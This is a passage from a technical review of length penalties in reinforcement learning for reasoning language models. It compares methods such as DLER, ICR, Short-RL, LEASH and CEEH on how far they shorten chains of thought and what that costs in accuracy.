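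With ThinkPrune, the distilled 1.5B model used 65% fewer tokens and gained 0.6 points of accuracy on average, while QwQ-32B used 49% fewer and lost 3.2 points. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. The distilled model had only learned to imitate another model's reasoning, so reinforcement learning could still improve it, whereas QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, which is the same distilled model after reinforcement learning, also lost accuracy, dropping 2.5 points with 43% fewer tokens.

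DeepScaleR is the better guide to how much accuracy a small model loses when its reasoning is shortened, because it had less to gain from the rest of the training. But model size isn't the only thing that affects the loss.

### Short and long answers to the same question

Comparing benchmarks mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* by comparing answers to the same question. They used the two small models from the ThinkPrune experiments, distilled Qwen 1.5B and DeepScaleR, and sampled ten answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH. They then sorted each question's answers by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. The table shows the most accurate rank and the average lengths in tokens.

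| Model | Dataset | Most accurate rank | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 4th shortest | 667 | 842 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 2nd shortest | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 2nd shortest | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | Shortest | 2,460 | 6,106 |

In three of the four cases, accuracy rose slightly with length and then fell. With DeepScaleR, the shortest of the ten answers was already correct for over 80% of questions. With the distilled model, it was correct for over 60% of questions on GSM8K and over 70% on MATH. For about 5% of questions with DeepScaleR and 10% with the distilled model, the second-longest answer was correct but the longest was wrong.

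These results don't show that cutting a long answer short would make it correct, since the model may have written more because it was stuck. The token limit also exaggerates the decline. Su and colleagues stopped generation at 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many of the longest answers probably counted as wrong because they never finished.

They also tested whether models write more when a question is harder. They called a question easy for a model if the model got it right in all ten attempts, and hard if it got it wrong in all ten. Among easy questions, models wrote more on the harder ones. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that were easy for both models, and 2,833 on those that were easy for it but not for the other model.

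The pattern was less consistent on the hardest questions. DeepScaleR averaged 6,646 tokens on MATH questions that it sometimes solved and the distilled model never did, but only 5,846 on those that neither solved. Su and colleagues call this underthinking and suggest that the model either doesn't recognize how hard these questions are or lacks the knowledge to go further. The distilled model instead wrote more on the questions that neither solved, averaging 6,500 tokens, compared with 5,412 on those that only it sometimes solved. On GSM8K, both models wrote less on questions that neither solved, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

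The evidence for underthinking is therefore modest, with one clear case in four. More tokens may not have helped, since neither model solved these questions even once. But this part of the study used no length penalty. If a model already stops early on some of its hardest questions, a penalty that shortens everything will make that worse.

### What happens if training always prefers the shorter answer?

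Su and colleagues then trained both models to give shorter answers, without checking whether the answers were correct. They sampled two answers to each question, labeled the shorter one as chosen, and trained with SimPO, using a β of 2 and a γ of 1. The preference for brevity came from these labels, not from SimPO's length normalization.

Su and colleagues found that average response length on the test sets fell by about 30 to 60%. Accuracy went up and down during training, but they saw no significant decline. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens in these tests, so the models trained to write shorter responses didn't benefit from a low limit.

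Although the method ignored correctness, it probably did so little damage because wrong answers were longer on average. When one of the two samples was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was more often right, so choosing by length gave roughly the same labels as an answer key would have. This would stop working once a model's short answers became guesses, because the rule would then reward the guesses.

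Much of the saving came from wrong answers, because they were longer to begin with. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly in 2,000 tokens each and 20 incorrectly in 8,000 each. It spends 160,000 tokens on each group. If training shortens the correct answers by 15% and the wrong ones by 60%, it saves 24,000 tokens on the correct answers and 96,000 on the wrong ones. The total falls by 37.5%, and four-fifths of the saving comes from questions the model gets wrong anyway.

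Su and colleagues found that correct answers shrank by only 10 to 25%. On GSM8K, wrong answers shrank by a much larger proportion than correct ones. On MATH, the proportions were similar, and wrong answers contributed more to the total reduction mainly because they were longer to begin with. An overall reduction of 60% can therefore overstate the efficiency gain on problems the model can solve.

### Evidence from a large deployed model

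Most of these experiments used small models and brief training, but DeepSeek (2025) has published a comparison at much larger scale. In December 2025 it launched V3.2 in a standard version for everyday use, which it described as balancing reasoning against length, and Speciale, which reasons for longer. It trained the standard model with a length penalty to limit cost and delay, and Speciale with a weaker one. DeepSeek's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the strength of the penalty should have mattered.

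The table gives scores and average output length, in thousands of tokens. HMMT is a high school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many fields. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and its scores are ratings, not percentages.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Fewer tokens in V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) | 30% |
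| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) | 30% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2 (18) | 94.4 (25) | 28% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3 (27) | 84.5 (45) | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) | 41% |
| Codeforces | 2,386 (42) | 2,701 (77) | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) | 56% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) | 40% |

The standard model scored 3 to 7 points lower on the seven tests that report percentages. DeepSeek says that removing the length constraint improved performance. The gaps are larger than most of the average losses in the smaller experiments, which makes sense because nearly all of these benchmarks are difficult.

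The two models also differed in ways other than the penalty. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks, while the standard model also learned to use tools and handle general requests. Speciale also received extra data and a separate reward method for mathematical proofs. The gaps therefore don't measure the effect of the penalty alone, and some of the improvement may come from specialization.

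The problems themselves did not require more tokens than the standard V3.2 model used. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher than V3.2 on all eight benchmarks and used fewer tokens on seven of them. On the February HMMT problems, Gemini scored 97.5% with about 16,000 tokens, while V3.2 scored 92.5% with 19,000. The number of tokens a problem requires depends on how well the model reasons, so a limit that lowers one model's score by several points may not lower a better model's score.

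## Is the lost accuracy due to missing reasoning or to faulty training?

Both probably contribute, although the evidence for faulty training is more direct. Some problems need a minimum amount of written reasoning, and a model that writes less will fail on them however well it was trained. But two teams report pairs of models whose answers are about the same length on average and whose accuracy differs by 5 points, so length can't explain the whole loss.

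If accuracy fell because reasoning is missing, it should depend mainly on length, and no change to the training algorithm should restore it unless the answers get longer again. If it fell because the training was faulty, a better algorithm should restore it at the same length.

### Do problems have a minimum length?

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tested several models with 31 prompts that asked for brevity in different ways, such as using only numbers, ignoring grammar or keeping to a word limit. Accuracy depended far more on how much the model wrote than on the style. On university-level mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 81% with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, 79% with 189 tokens when told to ignore grammar, and 42% with 10 tokens when told to give only the answer.

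They propose that each question has a "token complexity", a length above which a given model answers correctly and below which it fails. For each question they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and these thresholds classified 90 to 97% of answers correctly on average. But a threshold can reach 90% even if length makes no difference. For example, if a model answers a question correctly with 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold below its shortest answer classifies 90% of the answers correctly. The threshold is also specific to each model, so training might lower it.

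In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model of a language model in which only a limited amount of information about the input can go into each new token. They proved that the minimum amount of reasoning grows at least in proportion to the size of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding numbers that add up to a target, and telling whether a path connects two points in a network.

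They also tested GPT-5.2 with its internal reasoning switched off. On the number and network tasks, accuracy with limits of 50 and 100 words was well below what the model achieved with more room, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the largest inputs. With internal reasoning on, the model used many more tokens than 200 words require. So the minimum a task needs can be far below what a model normally writes. The proof does not show how many tokens a competition problem needs.

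### DLER's case for faulty training

*DLER*, from a team at NVIDIA, attributes the lost accuracy to the training algorithm. The team used the simplest penalty, truncation, which, as in ThinkPrune, gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a token limit. They trained the distilled Qwen 7B model on 40,000 competition-level problems with a 4,000-token limit. Under ordinary GRPO, the outputs got shorter and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They identified three faults and changed the training to address each.

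The first is bias in the advantages. Early in training, the limit cuts off many rollouts, so rewards depend partly on which ones happened to finish. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the effect of chance. If one of 16 rollouts earns a reward, its advantage is +3.87, whereas if eight do, each gets +1. The NVIDIA team divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. In a batch of just these two groups, the rewarded rollouts would get +2.39 in the first group and +1.27 in the second.

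With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and reached about 3% above GRPO's at a similar length. (The paper's proof that noisier rewards cause more bias has a mistake in its last step, which treats a factor as growing with the standard deviation when the formula makes it shrink. The experiment is the better evidence.)

The second fault is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the model stops trying different lines of reasoning. GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model generated the rollout. A token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The tokens that hit this limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new step. Raising the limit from 20% to 28% stopped the collapse. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning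 Compression* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which shortening lowers entropy while exploration raises it, and recommends training for the two in separate stages.

The third fault is sparse reward. At the start, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every rollout ran over the length limit. Later, all 16 earned 1 on about 40% of problems. The model learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts earn the same reward, so the team discarded these problems and sampled more until the batch was full. Average length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the limit, without this step, but with it length dropped quickly and then rose again as the model learned to solve harder problems.

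The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the full recipe.

| Benchmark | Before training | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 | 94.2%, 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 55.6%, 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9%, 7,461 | 84.4%, 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 5,199 | 53.9%, 2,058 |
| Olympiad Bench | 58.2%, 8,837 | 60.5%, 2,592 |

On average the answers were 69% shorter, and accuracy didn't fall on any of the five benchmarks. The team then combined its recipe with penalties from other methods. With Laser, an existing penalty, it got higher accuracy than the published Laser models at similar or shorter lengths, as expected if faulty training caused the lost accuracy. But with the recipe held constant, changing the penalty only traded length against accuracy, so better training had reduced the accuracy lost to shortening but hadn't eliminated it.

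### Other signs that training is at fault

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used truncation, and simplified GRPO to ordinary supervised training on the model's own short, correct answers. On the same 7B model, this method scored 72.8% across five benchmarks with 2,454 tokens, while L1, which trains a model to meet a length target, scored 67.3% with 2,356.

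The two methods' average lengths are closer than their lengths on individual benchmarks. L1 used more tokens per problem than the simpler method on GSM8K (1,371 against 498) but fewer on AIME 2024 (3,390 against 4,594). Much of the accuracy gap may therefore come from how each model divided its tokens among the benchmarks. On AMC, though, the simpler method used fewer tokens and was 4 points more accurate.

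Some runs lose accuracy while their outputs get longer, which a shortage of tokens can't easily explain. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fraction of the output's length from every reward. Qwen3-4B's answers got shorter at first, then longer, mainly because its wrong answers grew, and performance got worse. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) truncated answers to problems their model had already mastered. Entropy collapsed, accuracy fell sharply, and the outputs became longer and filled with repeated text.

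That last result also shows that truncation isn't safe in itself. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), however, a penalty on every token drove accuracy to zero, while a hard limit on the budget kept training stable. The same kind of penalty can evidently succeed or fail depending on the rest of the training. *DRPO* (2025) traces the problem to group-relative advantages, which can turn negative for a long correct answer when the reward includes length.

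### Did all the accuracy return?

The NVIDIA team measured DLER's recovery of accuracy against the original model, but Arora and Zanette's control run showed that such a model can gain accuracy from reinforcement learning without a length penalty. A model trained with the same recipe and no length limit might have scored well above 55.6% on AIME. If so, shortening reduced accuracy by an amount that the table doesn't show.

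A stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, did lose accuracy after DLER training with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, while its answers shrank from 9,899 tokens to 3,867. The DLER team blames the public training data, which may have been too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by adding a quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, but length also rose, to 5,013 tokens, so the recovery doesn't favour either missing reasoning or faulty training as the explanation.

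The DLER 7B model also solved fewer AIME problems than the original when both had 16 attempts at each, a loss that single-answer accuracy doesn't show. The original solved 83.3% of the problems at least once and the DLER model 75.2%, though the DLER model more often solved the ones it could reach. It needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but those short attempts took less time than the original's 16 (85 seconds against 221), so the shortening may still be worthwhile.

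### What the fading advantage of short answers shows

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) provides the main evidence from training that length penalties eventually remove reasoning the model needs. Wang, Deng and colleagues trained models with two kinds of length penalty at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2, and measured the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts. The correlation began negative, so shorter rollouts were more often right, and moved toward zero during training. They call a negative correlation overthinking and a positive one underthinking, and conclude that the penalties first remove unnecessary text and then push the model toward underthinking.

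The token limit could produce part of this pattern. Training stopped every rollout at 8,192 tokens, so unfinished rollouts were both wrong and among the longest in their group. As the answers shrank, fewer of them would have hit the limit, which would weaken the correlation even if the answers had lost no useful reasoning. The correlation also only approached zero, so by the paper's definition the models hadn't reached underthinking, yet their accuracy was already falling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is coarse, since one batch can contain both overthinking and underthinking.

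They also found that a larger coefficient gave lower accuracy for the same reduction in length. They rightly present this as a danger of rewarding brevity, but it doesn't fit an explanation based on length alone. If only the amount of reasoning mattered, two models that had shortened their answers equally would score about the same, regardless of how quickly the answers had shrunk during training.

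Their own method, ICR, has no length penalty. It adds a term to GRPO that reinforces the shortest correct rollout in each group. Leaving out the clipping, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{ICR}} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\right]$$

Here S contains the shortest correct rollout, or several if they tie, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In effect, the term adds α to that rollout's advantage. Suppose two rollouts are correct, at 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and two are wrong. Plain GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If α is 0.5, ICR gives +1.5, +1, −1 and −1. The longer correct answer still gets +1, and a wrong answer gets no bonus for being short. When every rollout is correct, ICR still rewards the shortest for its length, but α controls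 how strongly.

The table compares ICR on Qwen3-4B with a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens. The last row averages seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | ICR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.8%, 1,602 | 95.1%, 612 | 94.5%, 777 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6%, 4,681 | 93.6%, 1,884 | 91.8%, 2,127 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.9%, 12,354 | 67.0%, 6,588 | 54.8%, 6,674 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.5%, 12,759 | 52.6%, 7,274 | 44.5%, 7,350 |
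| HMMT 2025 | 31.2%, 13,920 | 32.6%, 8,442 | 26.1%, 8,535 |
| Average | 68.4%, 8,809 | 71.3%, 4,716 | 66.3%, 4,712 |

This is the best matched comparison so far. On the three competitions the two models' answers differ in length by little more than 1%, and their accuracy differs by 6 to 12 points. The penalized model had room for enough reasoning to do better, and didn't learn to use it. (The original model's scores are probably too low, because the tests stopped at 16,384 tokens and its competition answers averaged over 12,000.)

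The result comes from one training run per method, and it didn't hold for every model. On the distilled Qwen 7B, the penalty matched ICR's accuracy with 13% fewer tokens.

### Why accuracy can peak at an intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy in their three small models usually peaked at an intermediate answer length and fell as answers grew longer, on both mathematics and code. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% at more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, however, the accuracy of two of the models rose over the whole range of lengths tested (from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base). AIME 2025 was the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, so the peak there may lie beyond the longest outputs in the experiment.

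Mode accuracy, which depends only on the most frequent answer, generally kept rising. If p_i(a) is the share of samples on problem i that give answer a, and a_i\* is the correct answer, the two measures over n problems are

$$\text{sample accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(a_i^*), \qquad \text{mode accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_a p_i(a) = a_i^*\big]$$

An invented example with two problems and ten samples of each shows how they can move apart.

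| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10 right | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 70% | 50% |
| Long reasoning | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers | 60% | 100% |

On the second problem, the short-reasoning model tends to make the same mistake. With longer reasoning, it avoids that mistake often enough that the right answer becomes the most common one. But each additional step can also introduce an error, and these errors lead to different wrong answers.

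Accuracy therefore drops at the long end because answers are scattered, and trimming can repair it. An earlier version of the paper found that at the short end, the most common answer was itself more often wrong. Nohara and colleagues attribute this to too few reasoning steps, but also suggest that strong penalties make training favor brevity over correctness. Their experiments can't separate the two causes, because the models with the shortest outputs also had the strongest penalties.

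The best length also varies by question. He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models without any length training. On questions the models got right 25 to 75% of the time, they did best when their answers were near the average length of their correct ones, or slightly shorter. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions, so an average over a whole benchmark can hide the effect.

### How to separate the two explanations

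The explanations are compatible, because each can account for part of the same loss. Let A be the accuracy of a model trained to an average length L, A\*(L) the best accuracy that any training could reach at that length, and A\* the best at any length. Then

$$A^* - A = \underbrace{\big(A^* - A^*(L)\big)}_{\text{missing reasoning}} + \underbrace{\big(A^*(L) - A\big)}_{\text{faulty training}}$$

If the three accuracies are 80% for A\*, 74% for A\*(L) and 65% for A, missing reasoning accounts for 6 of the lost points and faulty training for 9. Nobody knows the true value of A\*(L), but it is at least as high as the accuracy of any better model whose answers are the same length. In the Qwen3-4B comparison, the penalized model lost at least 5 points to faulty training. There's no sign that ICR's answers were too short on average, since plain GRPO scored lower (69.5%) with longer ones (5,689 tokens).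 Adding the penalty to ICR cut the length to 4,101 tokens and the accuracy to 67.5%, and either missing reasoning or faulty training could explain that drop.

Removing the penalty and training further doesn't show whether the lost accuracy was due to missing reasoning or to faulty training. Li, Duo and colleagues shortened Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers by 21%, which lowered accuracy by less than a point, then trained for accuracy alone. The lost accuracy came back, but the answers were then only 10% shorter than the originals, and only 3% shorter after a second round. The model may have needed the extra tokens, or training without a penalty may simply have lengthened its answers, as it often does.

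To settle the question, developers would need to train the same model on the same data with plain GRPO and with a corrected recipe such as DLER's, each at several length limits and with no limit, and repeat every run with different random seeds. They would need to compare the models at equal lengths on the same problems, because models with the same average length can still differ in how well they divide tokens between easy and hard problems. An accuracy gap between the two recipes at the same length would indicate faulty training, while a drop under both recipes below some length would indicate missing reasoning. None of these teams ran the full comparison.

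Even if several training recipes show the same drop in accuracy, one that nobody has tried yet might avoid it. Tasks with a proven minimum reasoning length would help identify the cause, and Tomlinson and colleagues recommend testing models trained to reason more briefly on inputs of increasing size. A model that fails because it has too few tokens should solve small networks and start to fail as they grow, and a larger token budget should move the point of failure to larger networks. If a model already fails on small networks, where its budget is ample, the failure has some other cause.

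## Which penalty designs avoid over-shortening?

Several penalty designs have made reasoning much shorter without lowering average accuracy. Most of them give wrong answers no credit for being short, and some also stop rewarding brevity once a correct answer is short enough. Their developers have rarely tested each feature separately. Simpler remedies, such as stopping training early, sometimes work almost as well.

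### When to penalize

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about groups of two to eight people. When they used Kimi k1.5's length penalty from the start, outputs soon became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell. They attribute this to the penalty on long wrong answers, which discouraged the model from trying different approaches, and to penalizing length while the model still needed long attempts to learn to solve the puzzles.

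Their own method, Short-RL, penalizes an answer only under three conditions. The answer must be correct, it must exceed the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a tolerance δ, and the batch's accuracy must be close to the best so far (within 5 points for the puzzles). While accuracy is high enough, each correct answer of length ℓ gets an extra reward of

$$b = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \ell \le \ell_{\min} + \delta \\[4pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

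where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers in the group. If four correct answers have 1,000, 1,150, 1,600 and 2,000 tokens and δ is 200, they get 0.5, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.5.

With the tolerance, the pressure to shorten stops once every correct answer is within 200 tokens of the shortest, because they all earn the same reward. A plain penalty under GRPO has no such stopping point. With δ set to zero, the model wrote the shortest outputs but was less accurate. Applying the penalty regardless of accuracy also shortened outputs and tended to lower accuracy.

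The table gives accuracy and final output length for the puzzles and for one of three mathematics recipes the team tried.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79%, 2,632 | 47.2%, 3,072 |
| Kimi's penalty, added after ordinary training | 82%, 763 | 46.8%, 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68%, 843 | 35.5%, 1,537 |
| Cosine length reward | 76%, 793 | 45.8%, 1,621 |
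| Short-RL | 93%, 535 | 48.0%, 1,700 |

(The paper labels the cosine reward "ThinkPrune", but Hou and colleagues' method of that name cuts off rollouts and has no length term.)

In mathematics, adding Kimi's penalty after ordinary training worked almost as well as Short-RL. On the other two recipes, the delayed penalty scored 43.3% and 42.8%, and Short-RL scored 42.9% and 43.9%, with outputs of similar length. Waiting until the model is competent may therefore matter more than the other two conditions. Short-RL's clearer advantage is that it cut average rollout length over the whole of training, by 11 to 33% in mathematics and 40% on the puzzles, whereas a delayed penalty does not shorten rollouts during the first stage. The 14-point gain on the puzzles is harder to interpret because there was no similar gain in mathematics.

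Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, decide for each problem whether to penalize length. Their method, GRPO-λ, samples 16 rollouts per problem and ranks the problems in each batch by their share of correct answers. The top 20% get Arora and Zanette's penalty with α = 0.2, and the rest get the usual reward of 1 or 0. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy and length over five benchmarks.

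| Training | Average accuracy | Share of original length | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1%, 15,326 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 82.3% | 98% | 72.7%, 15,154 |
| Penalty on every problem, stopped early | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9%, 9,266 |
| Penalty on every problem, full run | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1%, 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4%, 8,714 |

With the penalty on every problem, accuracy began to fall after 40 training steps, while GRPO-λ was still stable at step 100. But a developer who watched accuracy could have stopped the first run in time, and compared with that earlier checkpoint, GRPO-λ's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 1.5.

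GRPO-λ also applies less pressure because it penalizes only a fifth of the problems. Penalizing a random fifth would show whether choosing the easiest ones matters, but Dai and colleagues don't report that test. Because the ranking is relative, the top 20% of problems get the penalty even if the model has become worse at all of them. Short-RL's accuracy condition would switch the penalty off in that case.

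### How strongly to penalize

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, adjust the strength of the penalty during training. They choose a target length T and look for the most accurate model whose average output is no longer than that. The reward is

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(c - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{\ell}{T} - 1\right),\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. A wrong answer therefore earns −1 at any length, and a correct answer earns the full 1 anywhere below the target. After each training step, the coefficient changes according to the average length $\bar{\ell}$:

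$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}}{T} - 1\right)$$

The method keeps λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens, λ starts at 0.1, and the step size η is 0.1.

| Update | Average length | Change in λ | New λ | Reward for a correct 8,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4,400 | +0.01 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3,200 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

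The coefficient λ rises while the average output is longer than the target and falls once it is shorter. In the real runs, η was 0.005 or 0.05, so λ moved more slowly. On a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a target of 4,000 tokens, λ peaked around step 150 and approached zero around step 450. By then the average training output had fallen from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. A falling coefficient removes the pressure to shorten, but it doesn't reward the model for writing longer outputs again.

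LEASH divides advantages by the standard deviation, so its coefficient λ cancels when every answer in a group is correct, as other coefficients do under GRPO. If three of four correct answers are under the target length and one is over it, the three shorter answers get advantages of +0.58 and the long one gets −1.73, however small λ is. The target limits the pressure in such a group, because the rewards become equal once all four answers are under it.

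The team compared the adjusted coefficient with a fixed one. The table gives average accuracy and tokens on four mathematics competitions.

| Model and target | Before training | Fixed λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

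Adjusting λ raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points and produced shorter answers in two of the three comparisons. It hardly helped with the 8,000-token target, where the 4-billion-parameter model lost more than 5 points whether or not λ was adjusted. The update rule depends only on length, so λ keeps rising while outputs exceed the target, even if accuracy is falling. ACOER instead lowers its coefficient when accuracy drops. LEASH requires choosing a target length instead of a coefficient. The target is easier to understand, but it can still be too low.

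### Which problems to penalize

Whether a length penalty works can depend on the difficulty of the training problems. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu and colleagues divided a set of mathematics problems into easy ones, which the distilled 1.5B model solved in more than half of eight attempts, and hard ones, which it did not. They trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. When they used only the hard problems, outputs collapsed and accuracy fell on most benchmarks. Training on only the easy problems was stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

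The better of their two explanations is that dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large advantage. On a hard problem, an occasional answer that is both correct and short therefore has a large influence, while a correct answer over the limit counts as a failure. They also put part of the blame on a length penalty for wrong answers, but under this reward a wrong answer earns zero at any length.

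Two models had to find the area covered by a disk of radius 1 as its centre moves along a segment of length 5. The one trained on hard problems gave the area of the disk alone, about 3. The one trained on easy problems described the region as a rectangle with a semicircle at each end, got about 13, and checked its answer.

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers can go wrong. When Wu and colleagues left wrong answers out of the update, the only remaining contrast was between short and long correct answers, and output length collapsed after about 400 steps. Wrong answers need no length term, but training still has to penalize them for being wrong.

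Wu and colleagues used easy problems to train six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, average accuracy rose for five models and stayed the same for the sixth, while the models used 23 to 47% fewer tokens. Training lasted from 100 to 1,440 steps depending on the model, so some of this success may come from stopping training at a good moment.

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, keep the hard problems but treat them differently. Their method, CEEH, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy on each question. If the estimate is below the average for the dataset, the question counts as hard, and training adds a stronger incentive to keep entropy high, so that the model continues to try different lines of reasoning. A correct answer earns

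$$r = 1 - \beta\, \frac{\ell - \ell^*}{\ell^*}$$

where ℓ\* is the length of the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that question. With β at 0.1 and a record of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.8. ExpThink uses a similar record and collapsed when long correct answers earned nothing, but CEEH limits the penalty so that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

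CEEH applies its length penalty only when the model's current accuracy on a question is above a running estimate of that accuracy. The estimate moves a fifth of the way toward a better result but only a twentieth of the way toward a worse one. From 50%, a result of 75% raises it to 55%, and a result of 25% lowers it only to 48.75%. So if the model gets worse at a question, the penalty is likely to stay off for some time. CEEH also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so β keeps its effect when every answer is correct.

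On the distilled Qwen 7B model, one version of CEEH raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 70.4% to 71.3% and cut average length by 37%. Arora and Zanette's penalty, trained on the same data, resulted in 69.8% accuracy and cut length by 12%. Doubling CEEH's β lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.8% to 51.7% and saved only 2% more tokens.

These results don't show that sorting questions by difficulty caused the improvement, because CEEH also changes the form of the penalty and loosens GRPO's limit on making rare tokens more likely. DLER found that loosening this limit stops entropy collapse. Luo and colleagues report no version that encourages exploration equally on every question.

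A length penalty applied only to easy problems can also shorten answers to hard ones. GRPO-λ penalized length only on the problems the model solved most often, yet the model's AIME answers became 43% shorter. Its accuracy on AIME didn't drop, but the same effect could make answers to hard problems too short.

He et al. let the length term change direction. They sort the rollouts for each question by length and compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward favours longer answers if the longer half is more accurate, and shorter answers if the shorter half is. When there is no clear difference, the length term is zero. This could help a model recover after training has made its answers too short. But with 16 rollouts per question, each half contains only eight, so the direction may often depend on chance.

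### Which steps to penalize

A penalty on the whole answer charges for a necessary calculation and a repeated one alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to separate them with a method called SWAP. They divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measure how probable the model finds the correct answer a\* after each one:

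$$q_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \ln \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k), \qquad g_k = q_k - q_{k-1}$$

The gain g_k is the step's contribution. If a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer in its group, ℓ_med, SWAP calculates a total penalty P and divides it among the steps:

$$P = \lambda\, \frac{\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{med}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{med}}}, \qquad \text{penalty on step } k = P \cdot \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}$$

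The constant τ controls how unevenly SWAP splits the penalty across steps. Suppose an answer is 50% longer than the median, λ and τ are both 1, and the answer's four steps have gains of 0.5, 2, 0 and 0. The total penalty of 0.5 splits into about 0.11, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.18, so the most useful step gets the smallest penalty. SWAP also rewards a step that makes the correct answer more probable than it was after any earlier step. The penalty and the reward apply only to correct answers.

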